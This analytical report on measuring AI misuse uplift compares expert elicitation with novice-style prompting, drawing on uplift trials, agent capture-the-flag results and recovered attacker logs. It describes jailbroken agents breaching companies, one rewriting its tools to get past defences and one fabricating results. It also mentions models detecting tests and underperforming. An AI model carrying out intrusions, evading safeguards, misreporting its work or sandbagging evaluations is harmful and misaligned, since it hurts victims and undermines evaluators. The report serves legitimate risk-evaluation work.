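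The comparison with models working alone is more useful for predicting misuse. The table shows the medical result and four of the biology study's benchmarks. The last column is the score of people with models divided by the score of models alone.

| Task | Models alone | People using models | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | about 95% | 34.5% | about 36% |
| Molecular biology techniques | 49.2% | 25.3% | 51% |
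| Practical biology research (LAB-Bench) | 60.5% | 42.2% | 70% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 41.1% | 41.3% | 100% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21.1% | 27.8% | 132% |

The pathogen figure for models alone is an average across models, while the Humanity's Last Exam figure is for the best single model. People did better than the models on that exam, perhaps because they could search the web, compare several models and spend up to four hours on a question. A few also found the questions posted online, so the researchers stopped collecting answers early.

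An evaluator therefore can't estimate a novice's score by multiplying the model's score by a fixed ratio. The ratio ranged from about a third to more than one, and it differed widely even between tests of the same broad subject with the same participants.

When the researchers tested the models alone on these benchmarks, they used a plain prompt for each question, with no worked examples or expert help. So a participant who pasted each molecular biology question into the best model and copied its reply could have expected about twice the average participant's score. But participants did not know which model was best, and about half expressed uncertainty when models gave different answers. Most (83%) tried to verify what the models told them. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models did better.

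A prompt in everyday words imitates what a novice asks but not what the novice does with the answer. If beginners often reject good advice or choose the worse of two replies, then tests with novice instructions, like those with expert elicitation, will overstate what beginners would achieve with a chatbot.

The models gave no measurable advantage on one task, a long virology exercise in which all participants received the scientific paper it was based on. Participants with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers think the paper removed most of the need to search for information. An evaluator who gives everyone the key document can therefore make a model look less useful to novices than it would be to someone who had to find that document.

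### Knowing security and knowing AI

Novices also differ in how well they use AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 players in a 24-hour capture-the-flag competition at a university. The organisers wrote 17 new challenges, worth 7,700 points in total. The researchers provided a chat assistant that ran Claude models and analysed 2,299 messages from 38 of the players.

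Players rated their own knowledge of security and reported how many security challenges they had previously solved with AI, the measure of AI skill. The highest scorers knew a lot about security and had a lot of experience with AI. Among players who knew little about security but had more experience with AI, 64% reached intermediate or high scores and 91% solved more than one challenge. Among those with little of either, 85% solved at most one challenge. Two of the three players who knew security but had little experience with AI also solved at most one.

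Tang and colleagues conclude that skill with AI can partly make up for missing security knowledge. That may be true, but the evidence is thin. The groups were small (the figures of 64% and 91% are consistent with a group of 11 people), and some individual scores may include flags that teammates had worked out. The measure of AI skill also reflects security experience, because someone who has solved more than five security challenges with AI has practised security too. Most of the players were studying computing, so even the beginners knew more than a typical member of the public.

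Before the competition, 80% of players expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but in the chat logs the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with a short request such as "solve this". Players with more AI experience used recognised prompting techniques, such as taking a challenge through several logical steps, far more often than the others (66% against 23%). They also succeeded in more of their tasks (62% against 27%), but they may have been better at the challenges themselves, so the techniques may not explain the whole difference.

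Some of the weakest teams repeatedly gave the model the same challenge with only the original description. This worked 13% of the time, about half the overall success rate for novices. The players made all these requests in one conversation, where earlier mistakes could influence later answers. The formula for repeated attempts assumes that each attempt is independent, so it would overestimate how much such a player gains by trying again.

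Other beginners learned as they went. One player with no security experience asked the assistant to explain unfamiliar ideas, used its answers to give it new tasks, and finished second among the players who started with no experience. Testers who assume that every novice just pastes in text and hopes it works would miss people like this.

### The same challenges without the players

Tang and colleagues also ran four agent scaffolds with three models on the same 17 challenges. Each agent had the same challenge description and files as the human players, and could make up to three attempts within a spending limit. The table shows how many challenges each combination solved.

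| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's proprietary security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent, built for capture-the-flag tasks | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench's scaffold | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The best combination scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost roughly $95 in model fees. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 would have come third with 4,600 points.

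Many players had typed little more than the challenge description into a chat window, often using one of the same models. Claude Code received much the same text and did far better, so bad wording alone can't explain the players' results. Claude Code could run commands, read the results, install missing tools and continue without waiting for anyone. It also had three attempts, which gave it an advantage over players who gave up after one.

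The scaffold again made a large difference. Sonnet 4.5 solved 3 of the 17 challenges in Cybench's scaffold and 11 in Claude Code, which beginners can install.

A skilled person could still help the best agent. At the researchers' request, its developers returned to the five challenges it had failed and solved two of them by watching the agent and occasionally stepping in. This raised its score to 5,700 points, which would have won the competition. In one challenge, the agent had used up its budget trying to launch a program with a graphical window on a machine that had no display. Someone experienced with this kind of puzzle told it to examine the program's code instead. The agent also got another try at each of the five challenges, which may account for some of the gain.

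### Working code, unfinished attacks

In the Script Kiddie Uplift study, Che and colleagues found that most of the ten models they tested wrote functionally complete code for small attack tasks. They then observed 38 novices making 101 attempts at eight tasks, with either AI-written code or only the internet. Those with the code completed 0.88 more steps on average (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71).

The interval excludes zero, but it allows anything from a trivial benefit to nearly two steps. A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would get further than one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, so this result was not statistically significant. Che and colleagues attributed this to having only eight tasks, and the people with code did get further on seven of them.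 If the code made no difference, they would get further on at least seven of the eight tasks about 4% of the time.

Either way, working code was not enough by itself for novices to complete an attack. A test that graded only the code would have missed whatever still kept them from using it.

Weaker participants benefited most. Among people who worked both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this could be chance, because people who do unusually badly on a few tasks tend to do better on the next ones anyway.

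RAND's trial with 157 people found a similar pattern on whole attack chains. On the easiest of the three chains, access to a chatbot raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as a sign that the chatbot helped more with getting started than with carrying out the attack. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant.

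Uplift also depends on what people can do without the model, which a test of the model alone doesn't measure. The technical participants may have gained less because more of them could already complete the easy chain. Refusals also slowed participants down. Half of those with AI access were refused at least once, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-up messages. A test with safeguards switched off would leave out this delay.

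### When the agent does the typing

In all these chat studies, a person had to act on the model's output, but some people added little of their own. Tang and colleagues found that players typically ran a suggested command and pasted back the output within 23 seconds, and that they rejected fewer than 1% of the suggestions. The person who wrote the competition's challenges thought that such players had become little more than an interface between the AI and the computer. An agent with access to a command line can run the commands itself, so it doesn't need a person in that role.

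This could matter so much because the risk of a mistake adds up over a conversation. Suppose a novice handles each exchange correctly 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. The chance of finishing without a mistake is about 90% over two exchanges, but only about 36% (0.95²⁰) over 20. People can often recover from real mistakes, so the actual loss in a long chat would be smaller, but it would still grow with the number of things a person has to pass on correctly.

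In RAND's second test, Claude Code solved every challenge from the human trial. Sperisen and colleagues note that the harder challenges had been very difficult even for technical users, some with a background in security, who had up to eight hours and access to chatbots from August 2025. This is the clearest sign that results from chatbots don't carry over to agents, even if newer models explain part of the improvement.

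The human trial ended in January 2026, and by the time RAND published the results in late May, agents available in April could already do what its participants could not. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that safety research should concentrate on measuring how much a model increases a person's ability to do harm, instead of relying on fixed benchmarks. The comparisons above support that principle, but a trial can take months to run and publish, and by then attackers may have stopped using the product it tested.

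An anecdote from Anthropic fits the same pattern. Engineers without security training asked Claude Mythos Preview for a way into other people's machines and had a working exploit by morning. To calculate a success rate, we would need to know how many engineers tried, what they typed and how often they got nothing. As employees of the company that made the model, they may also have had better tools and advice than an outsider.

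The same report does show that the model needed little instruction when Anthropic searched for unknown flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe running Claude Code on a program's source code with a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. They say almost all the vulnerabilities came from runs in which no one intervened after the first prompt.

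The team used its expertise to design the process around that prompt. They had the model rank files by how likely each was to contain a flaw, started a separate agent on each promising file, and asked a final agent whether each reported bug was real and interesting. One search of the operating system OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. A novice could have written the prompt, but might not have thought of ranking the files or paid for so many runs.

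### Where people still matter

The number of messages is only a rough guide to whether a chat study applies to an agent, because it also matters who holds the information and who does the work. An agent can read a server's files and error messages without a beginner's help, but it needs a patient to describe their symptoms. The losses that Bean and colleagues measured came partly from what people failed to tell the model, and they would remain in any task where only the user knows the crucial facts.

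Software can get some of those facts by asking for them. Breda and colleagues randomly assigned 13,917 people to five versions of a symptom checker. Users led the conversation in one version, while the other four questioned them before settling on a diagnosis. Among participants for whom the researchers had a doctor's diagnosis to compare, the versions that asked questions were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led one. Agents that question their operators could similarly help a novice who has a vague goal and doesn't know which details matter.

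Physical work is harder to delegate to a model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to learn a series of virology procedures. Only 4 of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The researchers chose models that scored well on relevant biology benchmarks and arranged access without safety filters. People with models got further through the intermediate steps, but the benchmark scores did not predict how few would finish.

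Poor manual skill may not have been the main reason the novices failed. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth co-author (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. They report that models from 2026 do better. If wrong advice caused many of the failures, a newer model could help novices more even though it can't do the physical work for them.

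For network intrusion, where an agent can do nearly all the work itself, the chat trials probably understate what a novice could now achieve. No one has measured how much performance is still lost when a novice directs the agent. Researchers wrote the prompts in RAND's second test and launched the agents in the competition study, so neither experiment included a beginner who had to choose a target, phrase the request and decide whether to believe the result. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* followed only one newcomer using agents, who was already a skilled IT professional. A randomised trial comparing untrained people directing current agents with the same agents running alone would measure the loss directly.

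## What do recorded attacks show about low-skilled operators?

Researchers can sometimes see how real criminals direct their agents, because programs such as Claude Code and Codex keep session logs on the computer where they run. A log can contain everything the operator typed, the tools the agent used, and the model's reasoning. Some attackers leave these files where a victim or a security company can find them.

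### Fourteen companies and no sign of profit

OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an attacker who took over a server belonging to a friend of the researchers, put complete copies of Claude Code and Codex on it, and used them to attack other organisations. Before cleaning the server, the owner copied the attacker's files, which included more than 1,000 agent sessions and evidence of break-ins at at least 14 companies.

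The attacker gave Claude a target and a rough goal, and left it to do the planning, the technical work and some of the judgement. The attacker preferred short orders, such as "recon this" (survey the target). The security site HEAL Security quotes another, "get a shell" (gain a command line on the target). According to Help Net Security, Claude then researched the services that the target exposed to the internet, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, checked that it had access and collected data. After each success, it wrote a report on how it had got in and what the stolen data might be worth.

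He did this with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which OALABS Research describes as at least one generation behind the frontier. Safeguards rarely stopped him, with only ten policy violations recorded across all the sessions.

The researchers considered him inexperienced, partly because of his mistakes. He asked Claude to edit a résumé that contained his full name, and he later confirmed his home internet address to the agent. But someone can be bad at hiding their identity and still know how to break into a server. He also seems to have repeatedly stolen other people's copies of Claude. The copy on this server had belonged to a software developer, and the attacker's files contained several more. A complete beginner would probably not work like this, although the logs show that Claude had helped with the theft from the developer too.

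Nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money, though the companies still lost control of their data. Both agents raised most of their objections when he asked how to profit from the data, but he eventually got a list of options that included extortion and selling access. He may have sold something without mentioning it to the agents. If he didn't, breaking in was easier for him than finding a buyer or collecting a ransom, and a test that ends when the agent reaches the data would miss that obstacle.

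### A thousand servers for $27

In November 2026 SOCRadar, a company that tracks cybercriminals, published two reports on an attacker it calls BabidiGhost. He had left the home directory of a hijacked server open to the internet. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* summarises the first report. In nine days the attacker gave 1,801 plain-language orders to an agent that someone had modified to suppress refusals. The agent sent 5,779 requests to its model.

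Faisal's *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* quotes some of the orders that the attacker, BabidiGhost, wrote in misspelled French. One reads, in translation, "Make me 13 files of 1,000 full records with IBAN, nice and tidy" (an IBAN is a bank account number). When a defence blocked it, the agent rewrote its tools and changed tactics without being told to. BabidiGhost sometimes couldn't find the files his agent had produced.

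However, he was persistent and gave an average of 200 orders a day. A test that sends one vague message and waits for the result would therefore not imitate him well.

The agent targeted more than 50 organisations and datasets, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland. Of the 14 targets that SOCRadar examined in detail, the agent breached two, partly breached three, failed to breach four and only surveyed the other five. It took an insurer's customer database through a dashboard program that the insurer had not updated, and about 8.6 gigabytes of municipal archives from a storage system with a weak administrator password.

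Ordinary precautions worked against the agent. ThreatRoundup credits login codes, lists of permitted addresses and checks on the companies' own servers. The agent found 49 addresses belonging to banks but could reach none of them. A cryptocurrency exchange withstood more than 180 attack scripts, according to Faisal.

SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) reported that in four weeks an AI agent took over 1,093 servers running Metabase, a program for viewing databases. ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers* reports that the agent targeted 19,979 servers, so it took over about 5.5% of them. The recorded bill for the model was about $27, or two and a half cents per server taken over.

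The 5.5% doesn't measure the agent's reliability, because many of the other servers may have had no flaw to exploit. It also doesn't show how much the agent added to what the attacker could do alone. Programs that scan the internet for a known flaw are much older than language models, and ready-made code for the main flaw was already public, so a determined beginner might have taken over some of the servers without an agent. The $27 leaves out the hijacked machines and at least 15 other servers he used.

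The second report described the attacker's skill as low to moderate, whereas the first had described it as low. After the first report, the operation appeared to have ended on 14 November, when the model's provider cut off his access, but the second server showed that he was still giving orders on 25 November.

His dependence on someone else's expertise is also less certain than it first seemed. SOCRadar initially said that his agent came from the toolchain of BlackHatSect0r, a more skilled group, and that he was the second operator it had seen using it. However, the follow-up lists BlackHatSect0r among the names he operated under. If he only borrowed the toolchain, the case shows a novice benefiting from experts' work, but helping to build it would have taken more skill than a novice is likely to have.

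### Five commands for every prompt

A breach of Mexican government systems also left detailed logs. The activity began in late December 2025, and the attacker wrote to Claude in Spanish. The logs contain 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands, about five commands per prompt.

That ratio measures how much work the attacker delegated, not how much they knew. A professional delegating routine jobs to an agent might produce the same ratio or a higher one. The attacker also presented the intrusion as ordinary security testing, using professional terms, which suggests at least some familiarity with the field. Without better evidence about the attacker's skill, the breach should not count as a novice case.

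### Vague orders from experienced people

Experienced people also give agents vague orders. Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected a large set of attackers' prompt logs and related files. Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes a man who was building a system to send bulk email and sometimes told the AI only "u do it" or "u need to do it all". Talos rates him as intermediate to advanced at running email operations and novice to intermediate at writing software, but an evaluator who saw only those messages would probably take him for a beginner.

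His experience showed in what he did with the results. He suggested parts of the system's design, noticed implausible statistics that a real beginner might have missed, and made the AI investigate its own earlier work. Even so, the system's email authentication failed throughout the recorded period, and much of the log shows the AI repairing problems it had caused.

An attacker who gives vague orders may also have stored detailed instructions elsewhere. Claude Code reads a standing instruction file that the user can write in advance. In an extortion campaign that Anthropic described in August 2025, the criminal had put his preferred methods in this file, though the agent still made tactical and strategic decisions. Talos found a similar file from an attacker who harvested passwords and access keys. Under its instructions, the AI had to start at least three to five research agents before writing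 code for a new service. The attacker had also approved 121 kinds of command in advance.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations. It used automated routines to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. The human operator stepped in mainly to revise the written instructions behind those routines. Someone who judged this operator by the number or length of the daily messages would badly underestimate the expertise in the system.

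The same caution applies to the two apparent novices, because neither case shows what would happen if someone with no knowledge typed a single request into an ordinary agent. BabidiGhost's orders resemble the level 1 sentence in the earlier made-up task, but the agent that received them already had a specialised toolchain. The OALABS attacker used the words "recon" and "shell", which a layperson might not know, and he knew to point the agent at exposed servers.

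Talos concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. It found beginners who could make harmful tools that worked but did little, and who struggled to improve them. One beginner barely understood the code that an AI wrote for him to flood websites with traffic. He still seemed to control nearly 2,000 internet-connected televisions, but the AI kept resisting further changes once the basic tool was finished. Skilled attackers had built systems that repeatedly found previously unknown software flaws.

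### A score for concern

Anthropic's analysis of 832 banned accounts seems to point the other way. Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding three parts:

risk score = threat profile of the attacker + the model's contribution to the harm + observed or possible impact

The score adds its parts because multiplying them would give zero whenever one part was missing. Someone who has written working malware but has no known victim still scores high, as does an inexperienced person who produces something dangerous by accident. The score therefore measures how much an account should concern defenders, not whether an attack succeeded or was likely to.

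Technical sophistication is part of the score, so Guru and colleagues compared it with the rest of the score. The correlation was only r = 0.28, which means that differences in sophistication account for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest (r² ≈ 0.08). The number of attack techniques an account used correlated about as weakly (r = 0.27).

Over the year to March 2026, the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are moving towards more dangerous activities without becoming more skilled, though they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

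These results support testing with novice instructions. If unskilled people can be nearly as concerning as skilled ones, evaluators need to know what an agent does for someone who contributes little.

But the low correlation between skill and risk may partly come from how the score works, because it includes the model's contribution to the harm. An expert who needed little help could score low on that part and still do great damage. Guru and colleagues also included only accounts whose activities they knew in enough detail, and this selection could have made the correlation higher or lower than it is among attackers in general.

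The account with the highest score, 100, supports the case for expert elicitation. It belonged to the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state. The group tried to break into roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

The group used 30 techniques, which was above the median of 16 but not exceptional, since several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to the scaffold, which connected Claude Code to open-source tools for penetration testing. This let the agent carry out successive stages of an attack, decide what to do next and choose which data to collect. A test with a vague prompt in an ordinary scaffold might have missed what this group could do with the same model.

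By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated. Public software also reproduced much of the scaffold, so experts did not keep this advantage for long. Anthropic says the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably shows who is behind it. However, it chose the cases in that report because they were notable, and it describes them as not typical of misuse.

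Talos and Anthropic can both be right about skill because they assessed different things. Talos looked at how well attackers' projects worked, while Guru and colleagues at Anthropic scored how worrying the attackers' activities were. Beginners may now attempt the same attacks as experts, but experts may still succeed far more often.

The 832 accounts in Anthropic's data, which runs to March 2026, suggest that the OALABS attacker was unusual. While 69% of the accounts used AI to prepare tools, chiefly malicious software, only 54 (6.5%) used it for a later stage of a break-in, moving from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts.

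### Whose logs come to light?

Researchers usually get an attacker's prompts because the attacker was careless. The OALABS attacker ran his agents on someone else's server, and BabidiGhost left his files open to anyone. A careful attacker would have done neither, so the recovered logs probably overrepresent amateurs.

Carelessness does not reliably show that an operator lacks skill. Ahmed (2026), in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*, reports that SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to two ransomware operations, with AI chats, stolen passwords and 46 versions of file-encrypting software. The security company CloudSEK found the complete home directory of someone who ran a fleet of attacking agents through a messaging app. In another case, iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* quotes an investigator who thought the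 operator was neither unsophisticated nor among the best. The investigators in that case had the exposed server but not the prompts, so they could not tell how the operator had instructed Claude.

Failed attacks are a bigger gap in the record. When a beginner uses an agent and fails to break into anything, there is no victim to investigate, and security companies are unlikely to write about the attempt. Suppose 1,000 beginners try to break into a company and 20 succeed. If researchers recover the logs of half of the successful attempts and 1% of the failed ones, they will have about ten logs of each kind. About half of the attempts in their sample will have succeeded, although the real success rate is 2%.

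The reports also rarely show what a beginner would have done without AI, or what an expert would have done with the same agent against the same target. Recorded attacks therefore can't give a success rate for novices or measure the elicitation gap, but they can show that something is possible. BabidiGhost's skill is uncertain, but the OALABS case is fairly strong evidence that a person with little apparent skill can use an agent to break into real organisations repeatedly.

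Both attackers mostly got in where the defences were weak. In its two reports on BabidiGhost, SOCRadar found no previously unknown flaws. His 1,093 takeovers do not show that the same instructions would work against a bank that keeps its software up to date, and his failures against banks suggest that they often would not. But the weak targets included an insurer, town halls and a United Nations office's videoconferencing equipment, so attacks on them can still do serious harm.

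An agent's own log of an attack is also unreliable evidence. BabidiGhost's agent made up results at least once, and SOCRadar counted only the damage it could confirm. A researcher who accepts such a log without checking it will overestimate what the operator achieved.

Recovered logs are always somewhat out of date. OALABS's attacker used older models, and BabidiGhost's agent ran on deepseek-flash, a model cheap enough to attack thousands of servers for $27. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models in the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The recorded attacks therefore show what low-skilled operators could do with models weaker than those evaluators now test before release.

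## Which protocol better estimates real-world misuse risk?

Recorded attacks come too late to show how dangerous a new model will be, so evaluators have to estimate that from tests. The dispute over how to run the tests mixes up two questions: whether anyone could use the model to cause a particular harm, and how much harm to expect from everyone who tries.

Expert elicitation better shows whether a harm is possible. Estimating total harm requires a separate success rate for each kind of attacker, and the rate for unskilled attackers has to come from tests that use novice instructions.

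### What a failed test is worth

How much a failed test shows depends on how often the same test would have caught a model that did have the ability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out from two chances. One, q₁, is the chance that the test reveals the capability in a model that has it. The other, q₀, is the chance that the test seems to reveal it in a model that lacks it. After n independent failures,

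odds that the model has the capability = odds before the test × [(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has the capability, and the test never gives a false alarm (q₀ = 0). If expert elicitation would reveal the capability 90% of the time, one failure multiplies the odds by 0.1 and lowers the probability to about 9%. If novice instructions would reveal it only 30% of the time, one failure multiplies the odds by 0.7 and lowers the probability only to about 41%.

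The probability after a failed test also depends on the evaluator's initial estimate. If the developer's previous model could already cause the harm, the evaluator might start with a 90% probability that the new model can too. A failed test would then lower that probability to 47% under expert elicitation, but only to 86% under novice instructions.

The detection rates in this example are invented. To measure real ones, evaluators need a positive control, a model they already know has the capability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability. Running both protocols on the same control would show how much weaker the evidence from a failure is under novice instructions than under expert elicitation. However, the measured rate would be too high for a new model that, unlike the control, detected the test and underperformed.

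Repeating a weak test can make up for some of its weakness. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would do 100 times as much harm as needlessly delaying a safe one. By Kaur's rule, an evaluator who starts from even odds should release the model only once the odds that it is dangerous have fallen to 1 to 100. Two negative results would be enough if each test had a 90% chance of revealing the capability in a dangerous model, but at 30% it would take thirteen.

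Those failures would also have to be independent. Kaur counts an expert's whole session as one trial because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones. A new trial has to start from scratch with a different operator or random seed. Thirteen novice prompts that all leave out the same essential instruction would tend to fail together, so the later failures would add little evidence.

Answer hints in an expert's prompt weaken the evidence too, because even a model that lacks the capability may then succeed. Kaur gives an invented example of a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time with a dangerous model and 85% of the time with an acceptable one. If the two were equally likely beforehand, a success would raise the probability that the model is dangerous only from 50% to 51%, and a failure would lower it only to 40%. In practice, answer hints would probably help capable models as well,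 which would make a failure more reassuring, but a success would still be very weak evidence of danger.

### Four possible results

An evaluator who uses both protocols can get four combinations of scores. The table assumes that neither prompt gives away answers.

| Expert elicitation | Novice instructions | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model can do the harm, and lack of skill will not stop people from using it that way. The amount of harm depends on how many people try and how well their targets are defended. |
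| High | Low | The model can do the harm under skilled direction. Skill still limits who can use it, until experts' methods spread. |
| Low | Low | The model probably can't do the harm, if the expert test was likely to reveal it. The novice result adds little reassurance. |
| Low | High | The model can do the harm, and the expert test missed it. The evaluator should treat the model as if both scores were high and find out what went wrong. |

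An agent can score low with expert elicitation and high with novice instructions if the expert chooses an unsuitable scaffold or sends the agent after a false lead. The model might also be more likely to identify a long professional brief as a test than a clumsy request. With only a few runs, the difference could be due to chance, so the evaluator should repeat both tests before looking for other causes.

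A high expert score and a low novice score can support both sides of the disagreement over protocols. One side can point out that the model is dangerous, and the other that most people couldn't use it to do harm. Neither is an estimate of how much harm will occur. Novices could do a lot of harm even with a low score, since a 5% success rate produces many victims if thousands of people try.

### Adding up the attackers

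Several risk models estimate harm by multiplying how many attacks people attempt, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. For a mixed population, the calculation has to be done separately for each type of attacker and then added up:

expected harm = sum over attacker types of (number of people × attempts per person × success rate × harm per success)

In an invented population of 1,000 novices and 20 experts, each person makes ten attempts with the same model. Novices succeed 5% of the time and experts 30%. The novices have 500 successes (1,000 × 10 × 0.05) and the experts 60 (20 × 10 × 0.30), for a total of 560.

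An evaluator who applied the expert score to all 1,020 people would predict 3,060 successes, more than five times the actual number. Using the novice score instead would predict 510, which is only 9% too low. If each success does the same harm, the novice score is a much better single estimate because novices far outnumber experts.

The novice score becomes a worse estimate as experts' methods spread. If a fifth of the novices adopt a packaged version of those methods and succeed as often as experts, total successes rise to 1,060. Each additional 1% of novices who adopt them adds 25 successes. Applying the expert score to everyone therefore assumes a future in which all novices use the experts' methods as well as experts do.

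The comparison also changes if experts do more damage per success than novices do. The next table uses the original population and shows harm in units of one novice success.

| Harm per expert success | Actual total | Novice rate for everyone | Expert rate for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 | 510 | 3,060 |
| 20 | 1,700 | 700 | 4,200 |
| 100 | 6,500 | 1,500 | 9,000 |

If an expert's success does about 20 times as much harm as a novice's, the novice rate underestimates total harm by a factor of about 2.4, and the expert rate overestimates it by a factor of about 2.5. At higher ratios, the expert rate gives the better estimate. The choice of protocol therefore depends partly on whether novices or experts do most of the damage, which neither protocol measures.

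### Who does most of the damage?

Published estimates disagree. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) states that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of cyber harm, and that the risk often comes from a fairly small number of highly capable attackers. On that view, expert scores deserve more weight than the number of such attackers would suggest.

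Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, come closer to the opposite view. They divide attackers into five tiers and estimate the extra harm per year if the public had access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. The two least skilled tiers, whose attacks include phishing, email fraud and common malware, account for $49.65 billion of the $67.90 billion total, or 73%. But they chose the figures to illustrate the method, and fitted the baseline to an outside estimate of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime. They call the dominance of the lower tiers a modelling choice, so it is not independent evidence that novices do most of the harm.

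Their calculation still shows how much the estimated cost can depend on the success rate. For common malware and low-skill intrusions, they assume that AI adds 3 million attempts a year, that 12% succeed, and that each success costs $20,000, which comes to $7.2 billion a year. For skilled attacks on large companies, they instead use a 60% success rate, because Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's cyber range The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. Using 60% for the malware and low-skill intrusions too would have raised the $7.2 billion to $36 billion.

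The 12% was not based on a test of what unskilled people can do with the model. The lower tiers therefore make up most of the total but have less test evidence behind them than the skilled attacks on companies. Better novice tests could replace some of the guesswork about intrusions, but phishing and email fraud would need separate tests.

Some of the harm that people do with a model would have happened without it. In the invented population, suppose that without AI the novices would have succeeded 0.5% of the time and the experts 25%, which is 50 successes for each group. The model then adds 450 successes by novices and only 10 by experts. An expert's high score partly reflects what the expert could do without the model, so it can exaggerate the model's contribution.

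That example assumes that novices gain most from AI, which may not be true in general. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers nine kinds of attack, by groups ranging from amateurs to leading states. AI raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine, but neither low-skill nor high-skill attackers consistently gained more. Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine. For the other eight, the researchers used language models to simulate experts. In the one case with both kinds of estimate, the human experts expected a much larger increase in harm than the simulated ones predicted.

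The estimates for all nine used just two benchmarks, and the human or simulated experts judged what a given score would mean for each kind of attacker. This is an alternative to running two protocols, but it makes the difference between a novice and an expert a hidden part of someone's judgement. Separate test scores would at least give other people something to check.

### What a success rate leaves out

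A test directly measures only one of the four terms in the formula. In the study of nine kinds of attack, human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about success rates, partly because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

Errors in these quantities can be larger than the error from choosing the wrong protocol. If the invented population had 10,000 novices instead of 1,000, there would be 5,060 successes instead of 560. The same would happen if 1,000 novices each made 100 attempts. That many attempts is quite plausible with agents, since the attacker known as BabidiGhost aimed one at nearly 20,000 servers. Anterola and colleagues accept that the number of attacks may come to depend more on what AI can do than on how many people want to attack.

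A rise in the novice success rate can also increase the number of novices who attempt an attack, because people who hear that an attack has become easy may be more willing to try it. If that happens, an evaluator who multiplies the new success rate by last year's number of attackers will underestimate the harm.

Even the success rate is informative only to the extent that the test resembles real use. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 messages people had sent to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real messages. Most of the messages came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble attackers' prompts. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' prompts that would allow that comparison, so evaluators can't easily check their guesses about how a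 novice would word a request.

### When one success is enough

Ordinary cybercrime is frequent and each success does limited harm, so an average is useful. If an evaluator overestimates the success rate by a factor of two, the predicted harm will also be twice too high, and later figures on breaches and losses can expose the mistake.

A biological attack that started an epidemic could do more damage than years of ordinary crime, and nobody could wait for more data before correcting the estimate. Anterola and colleagues point out that none of the main terms in the estimate can be observed in biology, because there are almost no attacks to count, nobody has seen a sophisticated one succeed, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Non-state groups have had limited success with biological attacks because the weapons are hard to make and use, according to a think-tank assessment quoted in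 *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026).

For such harms, the chance of at least one success matters more than the number of successes. If five experts each have a 20% chance of success, 1,000 novices each have a 0.01% chance, and everyone makes one attempt, the chance that at least one person succeeds is about 70%. For the experts alone, it is about 67%. An evaluator who tested only with novice instructions and applied the novice rate to everyone would estimate about 10%, missing most of the risk.

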